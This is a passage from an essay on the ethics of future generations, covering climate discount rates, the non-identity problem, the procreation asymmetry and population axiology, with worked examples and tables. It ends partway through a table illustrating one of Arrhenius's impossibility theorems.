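The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate policy for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1%. Mogensen (2022) explains in *The only ethical argument for positive δ* that this figure allowed only for the risk of extinction, because Stern thought any pure time preference was indefensible. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% and complained that Stern's position came from the British utilitarian tradition. But Rawls, perhaps the best-known critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference.

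According to Drupp and colleagues, Stern's overall discount rate was 1.4% and Nordhaus's long-term rate was 4.5%. Preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $249 today at Stern's rate, but only $12 at Nordhaus's. The two values of δ account for a factor of only about four in this twentyfold difference, and the growth term accounts for the other factor of five. Stern and Nordhaus could therefore have agreed about impartiality and still recommended quite different policies.

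Nordhaus based his discount rate on market returns. These are weak evidence of how much future people matter, because interest rates partly reflect how impatient living people are about their own consumption, and people who haven't been born can't lend or borrow.

Market returns are more relevant as a measure of what else we could do with the money. If we invest $1,000 at 4.5%, it will grow to about $82,000 in a century, whereas spending it on a climate project that returns 1.4% will produce benefits worth about $4,000. Someone with a δ of zero could prefer the first investment for the sake of future people. But this argument works only if we make the investment and the proceeds reach the people climate change would harm.

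### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and 180 of them recommended a value for δ. The most common answer was zero, and 38% chose 0.1% or less. The median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. These answers don't support the UN climate panel's earlier report of a broad consensus for a rate of zero or close to it. The economists agreed more about the overall discount rate, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable.

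Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers the same questions. Of the 46 they found with relevant publications, 29 replied, but only 14 gave a figure for δ, with a median of 0.075%. This is evidence that philosophers favour a lower δ than economists, but the sample is small, and many philosophers were reluctant to reduce the problem to a few parameters.

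The philosophers' median value for η was 1.25, compared with 1 for the economists. A higher η raises the overall rate if growth is positive, and this largely cancelled the effect of the philosophers' lower δ. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's median values into a model of the climate and the economy, the estimated harm from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists.

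Some of the answers did not measure pure time preference. One economist wanted δ to include about 0.2% for the risk of a catastrophe. A philosopher recommended zero for wrongful harms to future people, such as climate change, and 1.5% for everything else.

*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) estimates the time preferences of 79,273 members of the public in 76 countries, and finds that allowing for their differences greatly increases the estimated cost of emissions. This is because low rates dominate the average over long periods. If half of us use a δ of zero and half use 3%, the average weight on a benefit in 500 years is just over a half, the same weight that a constant rate of 0.14% would give it. Averaging is a compromise between people who disagree, and doesn't show which of them is right.

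### Partiality towards nearer generations

The usual moral argument against pure time preference is that when people live does not affect what they are entitled to. Simon Caney points out that living later does not make anyone less deserving or their needs less pressing. Mogensen replies that this rules out only agent-neutral reasons for favouring earlier generations. We can favour our own families without giving them a higher moral status, and perhaps we may likewise care more about nearer generations, because the next generation includes our children, nephews and nieces, and our ties to later generations are weaker. Stern called this the only ethical argument for pure time preference that had some force.

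If the argument succeeds, when a person lives matters only because it roughly indicates how closely they are related to us. Someone could accept the argument and still think that a benefit is equally valuable whenever it occurs.

Parfit objected that partiality toward kin can't justify a constant discount rate. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so our distant descendants never count for less than strangers do now. Suppose a stranger has a weight of 1 and your child a weight of 5, and the extra weight halves with each generation. If generations are thirty years apart, the yearly discount rate soon falls toward zero.

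| Generation | Weight | Yearly rate from this generation to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 5 | 1.7% |
| Grandchildren | 3 | 1.4% |
| Great-grandchildren | 2 | 1.0% |
| Fourth generation | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| Fifth generation | 1.25 | 0.4% |

On these assumptions, one of your children never counts for more than five distant descendants. With a constant discount rate of 1% a year, one life now would count as much as 145 lives 500 years from now.

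Mogensen accepts that the discount rate must fall over time. At a constant 1.5%, one person today would count as much as about 1,710 people in 500 years. He notes that to discount future people this heavily, we would also have to value one of ourselves above 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would be excessive loyalty to one's clan. He suggests that the weight on future people should never fall below 1/500, though this would still let us put one of ourselves ahead of hundreds of strangers.

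A falling rate means generations will disagree about the same plan. Suppose we can give 3 units of wellbeing to someone in the fourth generation or 4 units to someone in the fifth. With the weights in the table, we should choose the fifth, since 4 × 1.25 is more than 3 × 1.5. But our great-grandchildren would see these two people as a child and a grandchild, with weights of 5 and 3. They would want to reverse our decision, since 3 × 5 is more than 4 × 3. John Broome considers this kind of incoherence in policy irrational. Mogensen answers that a society is not a single person, and that different generations can reasonably have different loyalties. This seems right, but it means we can't rely on later generations to carry out our plans.

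Parfit also thought that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, because it seems worse to divert a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger, even to save five other people. This example shows that we have extra reason not to harm our families, but not that our reasons not to harm strangers are weaker than we thought. If we bury toxic waste that will leak in 500 years, the people we harm will be practically strangers.

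### Whose descendants?

Kinship also applies only to one's own family. Most people in rich countries are equally unrelated to a Bangladeshi alive today and one who will be alive in 2126. When they choose between paying for a clinic in Bangladesh now and preventing floods there later, kinship gives them no reason to discount the later benefit.

Mogensen tries to avoid this limit by considering what everyone alive today has reason to do together. He imagines two mothers who can jointly save two of three drowning people: one mother's son, the other's daughter and a stranger to both. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, the next generation consists of the children of people now alive, so humanity as a whole may have more reason to help it than to help later generations.

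On this view, a group can have reasons of partiality that none of its members has. But humanity as a whole has no shared decision procedure, and Mogensen leaves open whether humanity must be an agent to have such reasons, and whether individuals would have most reason to do their part if it did have them. The analogy also doesn't fit climate policy well, because rich countries would bear much of the cost while much of the benefit would go to people in poor countries. An American who puts her own children ahead of Bangladeshis in 2126 would probably also put them ahead of Bangladeshis today, because she is partial to her family regardless of when other people live.

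It is even less clear that this partiality should guide governments. Mogensen thinks we must favour our closer descendants to some extent, but that most of the partiality people show is permissible but not required. Such permissions make most sense for individuals, who have their own lives to live. A government has no children, and we don't normally want officials to favour their relatives. It might still act on its citizens' concern for their children, but it also has duties to citizens without children, and its laws and debts will affect people long after those children have died.

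### How much we should save

Another argument for a positive rate of pure time preference, δ, is that without it we would have to sacrifice too much. If δ is zero, a small benefit that lasts long enough will outweigh any present sacrifice. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that we ought then to save at least two-thirds of our income, which he found unacceptable.

The result depends heavily on η. In a simple model where investments always earn the same return and the future is endless, the best savings rate is (1 − δ/r)/η. With δ at zero and η at 1.5, this is two-thirds. Raising η to 3 reduces it to one-third, because a higher η gives less weight to benefits for people who will be richer than we are. A modest δ does little to solve the problem. With η at 1.5, δ at 1.5% and a return of 5%, the best rate is still 47%.

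If the sacrifice is still too great, we can limit what morality requires of us, as Scheffler's personal prerogative does, without claiming that later people's wellbeing is less valuable. Favoring generations closer to our own doesn't remove the problem either. Mogensen points out that if the weight on each future person never falls below 1/500, a large enough future population could still dominate our decisions, and longtermism raises the question of whether it should.

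### An endless future

An endless future also makes it hard to compare outcomes by their total wellbeing. If every generation has a wellbeing of 1, the total is infinite, and it is still infinite if we double everyone's wellbeing. Discounting by 1% per generation gives finite totals of 101 and 202, so the second outcome ranks higher. Economists sometimes accept a positive δ for this reason. But it seems obvious that doubling everyone's wellbeing is an improvement, and we can reach that conclusion from the Pareto principle without any discounting.

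The Pareto principle conflicts with full anonymity, which requires that any rearrangement of lives among people leaves an outcome equally good. One example involves two streams of generations, in which each generation has a wellbeing of 0 or 1 and the pattern continues forever.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Stream B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

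Stream B is better for the first generation and worse for nobody, so the Pareto principle implies that it is better than A. But both streams contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s. We can match the first 1 in A with the first 1 in B, the second with the second, and so on, and do the same with the 0s. Stream B is therefore a rearrangement of A, and full anonymity implies that they are equally good.

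Economists usually respond by weakening anonymity so that it covers only rearrangements of finitely many generations. This finite anonymity still implies that swapping our lives with those of people in 500 years makes no difference, and it does not contradict the Pareto principle. But Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that a ranking of all streams that satisfies both conditions cannot be continuous (summarised in Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025, *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*). Continuity requires that if every stream in a series is at least as good as some stream A, and the series approaches a stream B so that the largest difference for any generation shrinks to zero, then B is also at least as good as A.

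Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, showed that the problem doesn't depend on continuity. No function can give every stream a number such that better streams get higher numbers and both conditions hold. We can prove this using only 0s and 1s:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one to each generation. For any real number *p* between 0 and 1, let S(*p*) be the stream that gives 1 to every generation whose fraction is below *p* and 0 to the rest.
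2. Change one of the 0s in S(*p*) to a 1. By the Pareto principle, the new stream gets a higher number than S(*p*), so there is a gap between the two numbers.
3. If *q* is greater than *p*, then S(*q*) has all the 1s in S(*p*) and infinitely many more. After swapping two generations if necessary, S(*q*) is also better than the changed version of S(*p*) by the Pareto principle. The gap for *q* is therefore entirely above the gap for *p*.
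4. Each gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, these fractions are all different. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

A ranking can exist even if no function represents it, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both conditions. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they can pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that we can't prove such rankings exist without a strong form of this axiom. In practice, this means nobody can write one down, so a government could not use one to choose a policy. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) uses Lauwers's method to reach a similar conclusion about rankings that favour reducing inequality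 between two generations.

Greinecker and Nielsen disprove another of Zame's claims, that any strict ranking that treats generations equally in this way would fail to compare most pairs of streams. They show that some rankings satisfy both conditions and leave almost no pairs tied. Zame's other theorems still hold, and these new rankings also depend on the axiom of choice.

### What we can keep

One option is to weaken the Pareto principle. The version in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) requires one stream to rank above another if it is worse for no generation and better for all but finitely many. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that a function can satisfy both this condition and finite anonymity if and only if the possible levels of wellbeing don't include a set ordered like the integers, with no highest or lowest member. This rules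 out any continuous range of levels. Whenever such a function exists, the one they construct also satisfies full anonymity.

However, the function leaves out a lot of information about the streams. When the possible levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, it first compares how many generations are at level 1. If infinitely many are at level 1 in both streams, it ranks the streams as equal. It therefore ranks a future in which everyone is at level 1 as equal to one in which every second generation is at level 1 and the others are at a million.

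It seems better to keep the full Pareto principle and accept that we can't compare some outcomes. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, replace full anonymity with a different condition. If one outcome is at least as good as another, it must remain so when we rearrange the people in both outcomes in the same way. This condition treats people impartially and is consistent with the Pareto principle.

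The two conditions do rule out a complete ranking. Suppose one stream gives 1 to the odd-numbered generations and 0 to the rest, and another does the reverse. Swapping odd and even generations turns each stream into the other, so neither can be better, and a complete ranking must rank them as equally good. Now lower one odd-numbered generation in the first stream from 1 to 0. There are still infinitely many 1s, so by the same argument a complete ranking must rank this stream as equal to the second. The first stream would then be as good after the loss as before it, which violates the Pareto principle.

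Some older methods avoid this by comparing running totals. They favour the stream in which the odd-numbered generations do well, because it is ahead after the first generation, the third and so on. These methods satisfy finite anonymity but still favour earlier benefits. Goodman and Lederman instead take the difference in each person's wellbeing between two outcomes and add up these differences. One outcome is at least as good as another if the total is zero or more, or positive infinity, whatever order we add them in. If the result depends on the order, the outcomes are incomparable. They prove that no ranking that satisfies their two conditions and one further assumption about mixing outcomes can compare more pairs than theirs does, when each outcome contains only finitely many levels of wellbeing.

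Repairing the second dam instead of the first is worse for one child, better for the other by the same amount, and makes no difference to anyone else. These differences add up to zero in any order, so the two repairs are equally good even if the future is endless.

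## People who will exist only if we choose it

In the case of the two dams, the second child would live there whatever the town decided. Over a century, that is unlikely. Repairing a dam affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, and a different egg or sperm would produce a different child. If the town neglects the second dam, the child who drowns may be one who would never have existed if the town had repaired it, so it is hard to say whom the neglect has harmed.

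### The non-identity problem

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) compares three women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die of a disease at forty instead of living to eighty. Any child Sarah conceives will have the same disease. Clare's child will have the disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months, she will conceive a healthy child. Most people think that Ruth must take the treatment, that Sarah may have a child because its life would still be well worth living, and that Clare ought to wait.

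Suppose Clare could conceive Max now, with a life at level 60, or wait and conceive Nora, with a life at level 80. If she doesn't wait, neither child has a complaint, because Max has a good life and could not have had a better one, and Nora never exists. We can't say that Clare has made things worse for "her child", because that phrase could refer to either Max or Nora, and neither is worse off than they would otherwise have been. We also can't say that she mistreats Max, since Sarah treats her child the same way and does nothing wrong. If Clare acts wrongly, it is because of the child she could have had instead.

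The same problem arises for whole populations. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Parfit's case of a community that can either deplete or conserve its natural resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. The choice also affects who has children with whom, and when. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. After a few centuries, the people who exist under depletion might all be different from those who would have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, none of them is worse off because of depletion.

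Courts have also faced a version of this problem, when a doctor negligently fails to warn a couple that they are likely to have a child with a genetic disorder and someone later sues for damages on the child's behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most courts have rejected these claims, because with proper advice the couple would have had a different child.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. In the cases of Clare and depletion, this implies that the worse-looking choice makes nothing worse, though the view seems obvious elsewhere. The philosopher David Boonin accepts that these choices can have much worse results, but denies that an act can be wrong if it is worse for nobody. He points out that most people don't think it wrong to keep a small sum that could have saved a distant child's life, although giving it away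 would be better. Parfit replies that this comparison raises a different issue, how much we can be morally required to give up. If waiting two months is no burden to Clare, wrongs nobody and has a much better result, it is hard to see why she would be permitted not to wait.

### Deriving the verdict from anonymity

Principles that prioritarians and utilitarians share imply that it is better for Clare to wait. In each pair, the first entry is Max's wellbeing and the second is Nora's. A dash means that the person never exists.

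1. (60, –) is exactly as good as (–, 60), by anonymity.
2. (–, 80) is better than (–, 60), by the Pareto principle, because it is better for Nora and worse for nobody.
3. So (–, 80) is better than (60, –), by transitivity.

It doesn't matter that Clare can't choose (–, 60), as long as the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on which other options are available. The same steps apply to depletion if the two policies lead to the same number of people, since we can then match each person under one policy with a different person under the other.

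Person-affecting views reject the first step, which extends anonymity from swaps among people who exist in both outcomes to swaps between someone who exists and someone who doesn't. A critic can accept anonymity for the first kind of swap and reject it for the second without favouring Max or Nora. They could say that the two outcomes are incomparable rather than equally good, much as a defender of Taurek might say that Al's survival and Bob's are on a par.

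Francis, in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, raises a problem for this position by arguing in the opposite direction, starting from the verdict about cases like Clare's. Suppose that replacing someone with a different, better-off person always makes an outcome better, however small the difference. Then Max at wellbeing level 61 is better than Nora at 60, and Nora at 61 is better than Max at 60. If two things are incomparable, a small improvement to one doesn't usually make it better than the other, so Francis infers that Max at 60 and Nora at 60 are equally good. If so, we can replace the members of any population one at a time with different people at the same levels, and the outcome remains exactly as good. By transitivity, all populations with the same pattern of wellbeing are equally good. (If two populations overlap, we can compare each of them with a third that consists entirely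 of new people.) Anyone who accepts both transitivity and the verdict in every such case therefore has to accept anonymity for possible people.

A critic might prefer to give up the verdict. Francis answers with outcomes A, B and C in this table. D shows another problem.

| Outcome | Adam | Steve | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | – |
| B | 60 | – | 40 |
| C | 80 | 60 | – |
| D | 60 | – | 90 |

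Suppose that A is not better than B, because Adam is equally well off in both and Steve and Eve are different people. A and C contain the same two people with their levels swapped, so they are equally good by the ordinary kind of anonymity, and C is therefore not better than B either. But this is very hard to believe, since C is better than B for Adam by 20 units and has Steve at 60 in place of Eve at 40.

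D is a problem for a compromise that Parfit calls a two-tier view, on which we have reason to create better-off people instead of worse-off ones, but less reason than we have to benefit particular people. Suppose that gains from replacing one person with another get half weight. Moving from C to D makes Adam 20 units worse off and replaces Steve with Eve, who is 30 units better off than Steve would have been. That gain counts as only 15, so C is better than D. D is better than A, because Adam is at 60 in both and Eve at 90 replaces Steve at 80. But A is exactly as good as C, so C would have to be better than itself. The compromise may be a reasonable account of how strong our duties are, but it can't rank outcomes transitively.

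### Whether existence can be a benefit

The derivation compares Nora at 80 with Nora at 60. It never compares existence with non-existence, so it leaves open whether Clare benefits a child by creating it. The equal-weight axiom, however, concerns benefits, so it applies to creating people only if existence can be a benefit.

One argument that creating Nora can't benefit her is that a benefit makes someone better off than they would otherwise have been. If Nora had never existed, that would not have been worse for her. Bader takes this view in *The asymmetry*. "Better for Nora" compares two lives that Nora might have. If she doesn't exist in one of the outcomes, her wellbeing there is undefined rather than zero, so there is nothing to compare.

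Parfit rejects the premise that benefits have to be comparative. He imagines that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Causing Sam to have this life is clearly bad for him, and the fact that suffering is bad in itself is enough to explain why. We don't have to claim that non-existence would have been better for him. Parfit argues that a happy life can be good for someone in the same way. He also points out that we think killing someone harms them if the rest of their life would have been good, even though death is not a way of being badly off.

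Parfit's argument is persuasive against anyone who thinks that creating Sam would harm him but that creating a happy person can't benefit that person. It has less force against Bader, who agrees that a miserable life is bad to live but rejects comparing either a miserable or a happy life with non-existence. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, agrees with Parfit that we can benefit or harm people by creating them.

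If existence can be a benefit, Parfit can explain why Clare should wait. She would benefit Max by having him now, but she would benefit Nora more by waiting, and an outcome is in one way worse if it is less good for people, even if it is worse for nobody. The explanation is still person-affecting in this broader sense. But if the axiom covers such benefits, and zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, then creating Nora at 80 is as good as giving existing people benefits that total 80 units. Many people who agree that Clare should wait would not believe this, and her case gives them no reason to, because she has one child in either outcome.

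### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in the 1970s that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The fact that a couple's child would enjoy life does not, by itself, seem to give them a reason to have it. But if they knew the child would live in constant agony, that would be a strong reason not to have it. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the asymmetry.

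A natural explanation is that creating a miserable person leaves someone with a complaint, while failing to create a happy person leaves nobody with one. But this would mean that Clare does nothing wrong either, since Max has no complaint. Parfit also thinks we should aim at more than avoiding complaints, since we could avoid them by doing nothing. People whose lives are worth living may have reason to be grateful for them. He grants that giving people reasons for gratitude may matter less than not giving them reasons for regret, but he thinks the difference is only one of degree.

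Bader describes the underlying difficulty as a dilemma. If we can compare existence with non-existence, a miserable life makes the world worse, but then a happy life should make it better. If we can't compare them, we have no reason to create happy people, but we also seem to have no reason not to create miserable ones.

### Broome's problem

Neutrality about adding people matters for public policy as well as for decisions about having children. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, points out that when economists put a value on road safety, they count the people whom safer roads save but not the children those people go on to have. Over time, the descendants will far outnumber the people saved, and ignoring them makes sense only if adding people is neutral.

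The simplest interpretation of "neutral", "exactly as good as adding no one", leads to a contradiction. Suppose that adding Nora at wellbeing level 50 is exactly as good as adding no one, and that adding her at level 80 is too. Then adding her at 50 is exactly as good as adding her at 80. But her life is better at 80, and nobody else's is worse. So there can be at most one level at which adding someone is exactly as good as adding no one, whereas the intuition was that a wide range of decent lives are neutral.

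We can avoid the contradiction by saying that adding Nora is neither better nor worse than adding no one, nor equally good. Two options can both be incomparable with a third even though one of them is better than the other. Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy". In the first of three possible outcomes, Adam exists alone with a wellbeing of 80. In the second, Adam is at 80 and Eve at 40. In the third, both are at 70. The third is better than the second, since it has more total wellbeing and is more equal. If adding Eve at 40 is neutral, the second is not worse than the first, so the third isn't either. But compared with the first, Adam is 10 units worse off in the third, and the addition of Eve is supposed to be neutral. A bad change plus a neutral one should be bad overall, but here the neutral change cancels out the bad one.

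Broome expected climate change to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change the size of the population, probably by more than the number it kills, because each death or migration affects a whole line of descendants. If these changes are neutral in the greedy sense, they could make the overall effect neutral despite the deaths, and we could no longer say that climate change is bad. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the intuition that adding people is neutral, though he says it attracts him. But we would then have to put a value on every change in population, and he admits that we don't know whether adding people is generally good or bad.

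Rabinowicz (2009) defends greedy neutrality in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*. He suggests that two outcomes are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either. If it is permissible to prefer a world with Eve in it, it may also be permissible to accept a small loss to Adam for the sake of that world. This is a good answer when there are two people and a loss of 10 units, but it is much harder to accept when the loss is millions of deaths.

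Broome allows that the intuition could be true as a claim about duty. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one. This preserves only part of the asymmetry, because it permits the couple not to have the child, whereas Narveson thought the child's happiness gave them no reason to have it.

### Three attempts to rescue the asymmetry

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that we have reasons to give people wellbeing only on condition that they exist. Reasons to keep promises are conditional in the same way. You have a reason to keep any promise you make, but this gives you no reason to make promises so that you can keep them. It does give you a reason not to make a promise you know you will break. Similarly, people can satisfy the requirement "if you have a child, give it a good life" by having no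 child, and if any child of theirs would be miserable, that is the only way to satisfy it. Frick thinks the account can also explain our judgements about cases like Clare's.

The main objection is that the comparison doesn't rule out a further, unconditional reason to create happy people. Frick contrasts acting for people's sake with treating wellbeing as something to produce. Aaron (2022) grants that we should help people for their own sake, but argues that we can still have reason to create happy people. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an online essay, similarly argues that Frick conflates reasons directed at individuals with reasons that depend on their existence. This objection seems right. If parents can refrain from having a miserable child for that child's sake, we need a further argument to show that they can't have a happy one for its sake. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's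 Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider his account more plausible than earlier ones but also criticise it.

Bader accepts that existence and non-existence are incomparable, and compares shorter and longer versions of miserable people's lives to explain what is wrong with creating them. If a life only gets worse, then however short it is, it would have been better shorter. Suppose someone can end this life at any moment, and always does so when that would be better. For every moment at which the life might exist, there is an earlier one at which they would already have ended it, so the life never begins. Bader concludes that we can't consistently create such a life and also be committed to doing what is best for the person who lives it. A happy life creates no such conflict, because ending it early would usually make it worse.

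Bader's argument requires that lives have no first moment. If a life had one, it could exist at that moment before anyone was able to end it. It seems odd that the case against creating someone who will suffer terribly should depend on the structure of time. Bader also holds that benefits to existing people never give us a moral reason to add someone, at least when we consider everyone's point of view, and this has a troubling implication. Suppose that parents could have a second child who would be happy and whose umbilical cord blood would save their sick daughter. On Bader's view, they may have the child, but saving their daughter gives them no moral reason to.

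Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, asks what we ought to choose rather than which outcome is better. In one of several theories he sketches, we compare two options by adding up three things:

- the difference in total wellbeing for people who exist either way;
- the difference between those who exist under only one option, counting equal numbers on each side;
- the wellbeing of any extra people under the larger option, but only if their lives would be bad.

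Clare would have one child either way, so by the second rule she ought to have Nora. If she were choosing between Nora and no child, Nora's good life would not count, and either choice would be permissible. If Nora's life would be miserable, Clare ought not to have her.

Thomas also extends the theory to choices under risk, which earlier versions of the asymmetry handled badly. Any child might be miserable. If we count that risk as a possible harm and ignore the chance of a good life, nobody should have children. Thomas uses expected wellbeing instead, so a very small chance of a bad life doesn't rule out having a child who will probably be happy.

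A similar problem arises for groups. Suppose we could create Eve and Cain with good lives at 10 and Abel with a slightly bad one at −1. If only Abel's life counts, we should create none of them, and by the same reasoning we should welcome human extinction, since any long future will contain some bad lives. Thomas thinks that good lives can justify creating a few bad ones even though they never require us to create anyone. Mogensen (2021) likewise argues in *Do not go gentle* that the case for extinction misunderstands the kind of neutrality involved. The greediness that troubled Broome helps here because it lets Eve's and Cain's good lives offset Abel's bad one. But it is hard to explain why their lives could offset Abel's bad life and not a small loss to someone who already exists.

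The main cost of Thomas's approach is that "ought to choose over" is not transitive, as these three options show.

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

We ought to choose 2 over 1, because Adam is better off and the other two have good lives. We ought to choose 3 over 2, because the same people exist and their total wellbeing is 345 instead of 315. But we ought to choose 1 over 3, because 3 is worse for Adam and the extra good lives don't count. Whichever option we pick, there is another that we ought to choose over it.

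Thomas replies that this would be incoherent as a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, but not as an account of what we ought to do. For choices between more than two options, he borrows a method from voting theory, where majorities can also prefer one candidate to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The method gives an answer when all three options are available. But whether we may choose one option over another can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose the third. Bradley argues that the asymmetry itself conflicts with a plausible principle that rules out such dependence.

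## Comparing populations of different sizes

Anonymity gives an answer in Clare's case because she will have one child whatever she does. But many policies on climate, health and family planning affect how many people will ever live. We need a population axiology to assess these policies, which is a rule that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Giving everyone equal weight does not by itself determine which rule to use. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that someone who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing when the population size is fixed must still decide whether the total, the average or something else matters when it varies.

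### Three rules

Suppose *n* people exist, with wellbeing levels w₁ to wₙ. The three best-known rules give an outcome these values:

- The total rule: w₁ + … + wₙ
- The average rule: (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n
- The critical-level rule: (w₁ − c) + … + (wₙ − c), where *c* is a fixed level, usually above zero

All three rules satisfy anonymity, since the order of the numbers makes no difference. With a fixed population they also satisfy the equal-weight axiom and rank outcomes identically, because the average is the total divided by a constant and the critical-level value is the total minus a constant. Their rankings can differ when people are added. Under the total rule, adding a person improves the outcome if their wellbeing is above zero, the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Under the average rule, their wellbeing has to be above the existing average, and under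 the critical-level rule it has to be above *c*.

The disagreement can be extreme. Compare a billion people at level 100 with a trillion people at 0.2, setting *c* at 1.

| Rule | A billion at 100 | A trillion at 0.2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 billion | 200 billion | The trillion |
| Average | 100 | 0.2 | The billion |
| Critical level of 1 | 99 billion | −800 billion | The billion |

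The total rule's result is an example of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any number of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) paraphrases Parfit's description of such lives, in which people might work on an assembly line, eat potatoes and listen to Muzak, or have just enough ecstasy to outweigh their agony.

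Giving extra weight to the worse off, as prioritarians do, doesn't avoid this conclusion. If we add up the square roots of everyone's wellbeing, the total is 10 billion for the billion people and about 447 billion for the trillion, so the larger population comes out further ahead than before.

### The price of avoiding it

The other two rules avoid the repugnant conclusion but have other disturbing implications. With a critical level of 1, adding 1,000 people at 0.5 lowers the value of an outcome by 500, while adding one person at −100 lowers it by only 101. Under this rule, it is therefore better to add a person whose life is terrible than to add 1,000 people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

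The average rule also implies that adding a person whose life is worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. If ten people are at 100, adding one person at −10 reduces the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 reduces it to 75, so the first addition is better under this rule. One person alone at 101 is also better than a billion people at 100. In a case of Parfit's, sadistic tyrants make nearly everyone's life much worse than nothing, and will make any new children suffer slightly less. Having these children would raise the average, so it would count as an improvement.

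Defenders of the critical-level rule have to decide how high to set the level. If the level is 1, a trillion people at 1.2 are still better than a billion at 100, which is hardly less repugnant than the original conclusion. If it is 30, the lives just above it may be fairly good, but adding 1,000 people at 25 is worse than adding 38 people at −100.

One compromise, from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, multiplies average wellbeing by a number that grows more slowly with each extra person and never passes a fixed limit. This resembles the total rule for small populations and the average rule for large ones. But Arrhenius shows that it too implies the sadistic conclusion. In his example, each new person adds 0.9 times as much to the multiplier as the one before. If one person exists at level 100, adding two people at level 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at level −1 gives about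 94.

The philosopher Theodore Sider described a rule that avoids both conclusions by giving less weight to each successive person, starting with the best off. Suppose Jim has a wellbeing of 100 with a weight of 1, and Bob has a wellbeing of 20 with a weight of 2/3. Their combined value is about 113. If both were at 65, the combined value would be only about 108, even though their total wellbeing would be higher and equally shared. Like the other rules, this one satisfies anonymity, because Bob would get the larger weight if he were the better off. But it gives more weight to the better off, which violates the equal-weight axiom in the opposite way from prioritarianism. Sider offered it only to show that such a rule was possible.

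Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs a rule for ranking outcomes that satisfies anonymity and the Pareto principle. Under this rule, moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes an outcome worse. An outcome's value has two parts. The first rises with total wellbeing but never exceeds a cap. The second is the geometric mean, which for *n* people is the *n*th root of the product of their wellbeing levels. This second part counts as zero if anyone's wellbeing is zero or negative.

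Suppose the cap is 100 and both our populations are large enough to come very close to it. The billion people at 100 then score almost 200, and the trillion at 0.2 score about 100.2. But if one neutral life, at level zero, is added to the billion, the second part of their score vanishes and the total falls to just under 100, so they rank below the trillion. Sakamoto accepts that this does not solve the problem. He also proves that no rule can avoid both conclusions if it satisfies continuity, some weak conditions about equality, and the requirement that large enough gains to the existing people can always make up for adding one person at zero.

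### Why the conditions clash

In a series of impossibility theorems, Arrhenius proved that no population axiology satisfies certain sets of plausible conditions. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of six of them. The second is the easiest to follow. It has three conditions:

- Dominance addition: if everyone becomes better off and extra people with good lives also exist, the outcome is at least as good as before.
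- Inequality aversion: take any number of people at a high level, and pick a low level and one in between. If enough others are at the low level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the one in between.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size and have no inequality, the one at the higher level is better.

Starting with our billion people at 100, we can apply these conditions in turn.

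| Step | Population | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 billion at 100 | 100 billion |
| Dominance addition | 1 billion at 101 and 100 billion at 1 | 201 billion |
| Inequality aversion | 101 billion at 2 | 202 billion |
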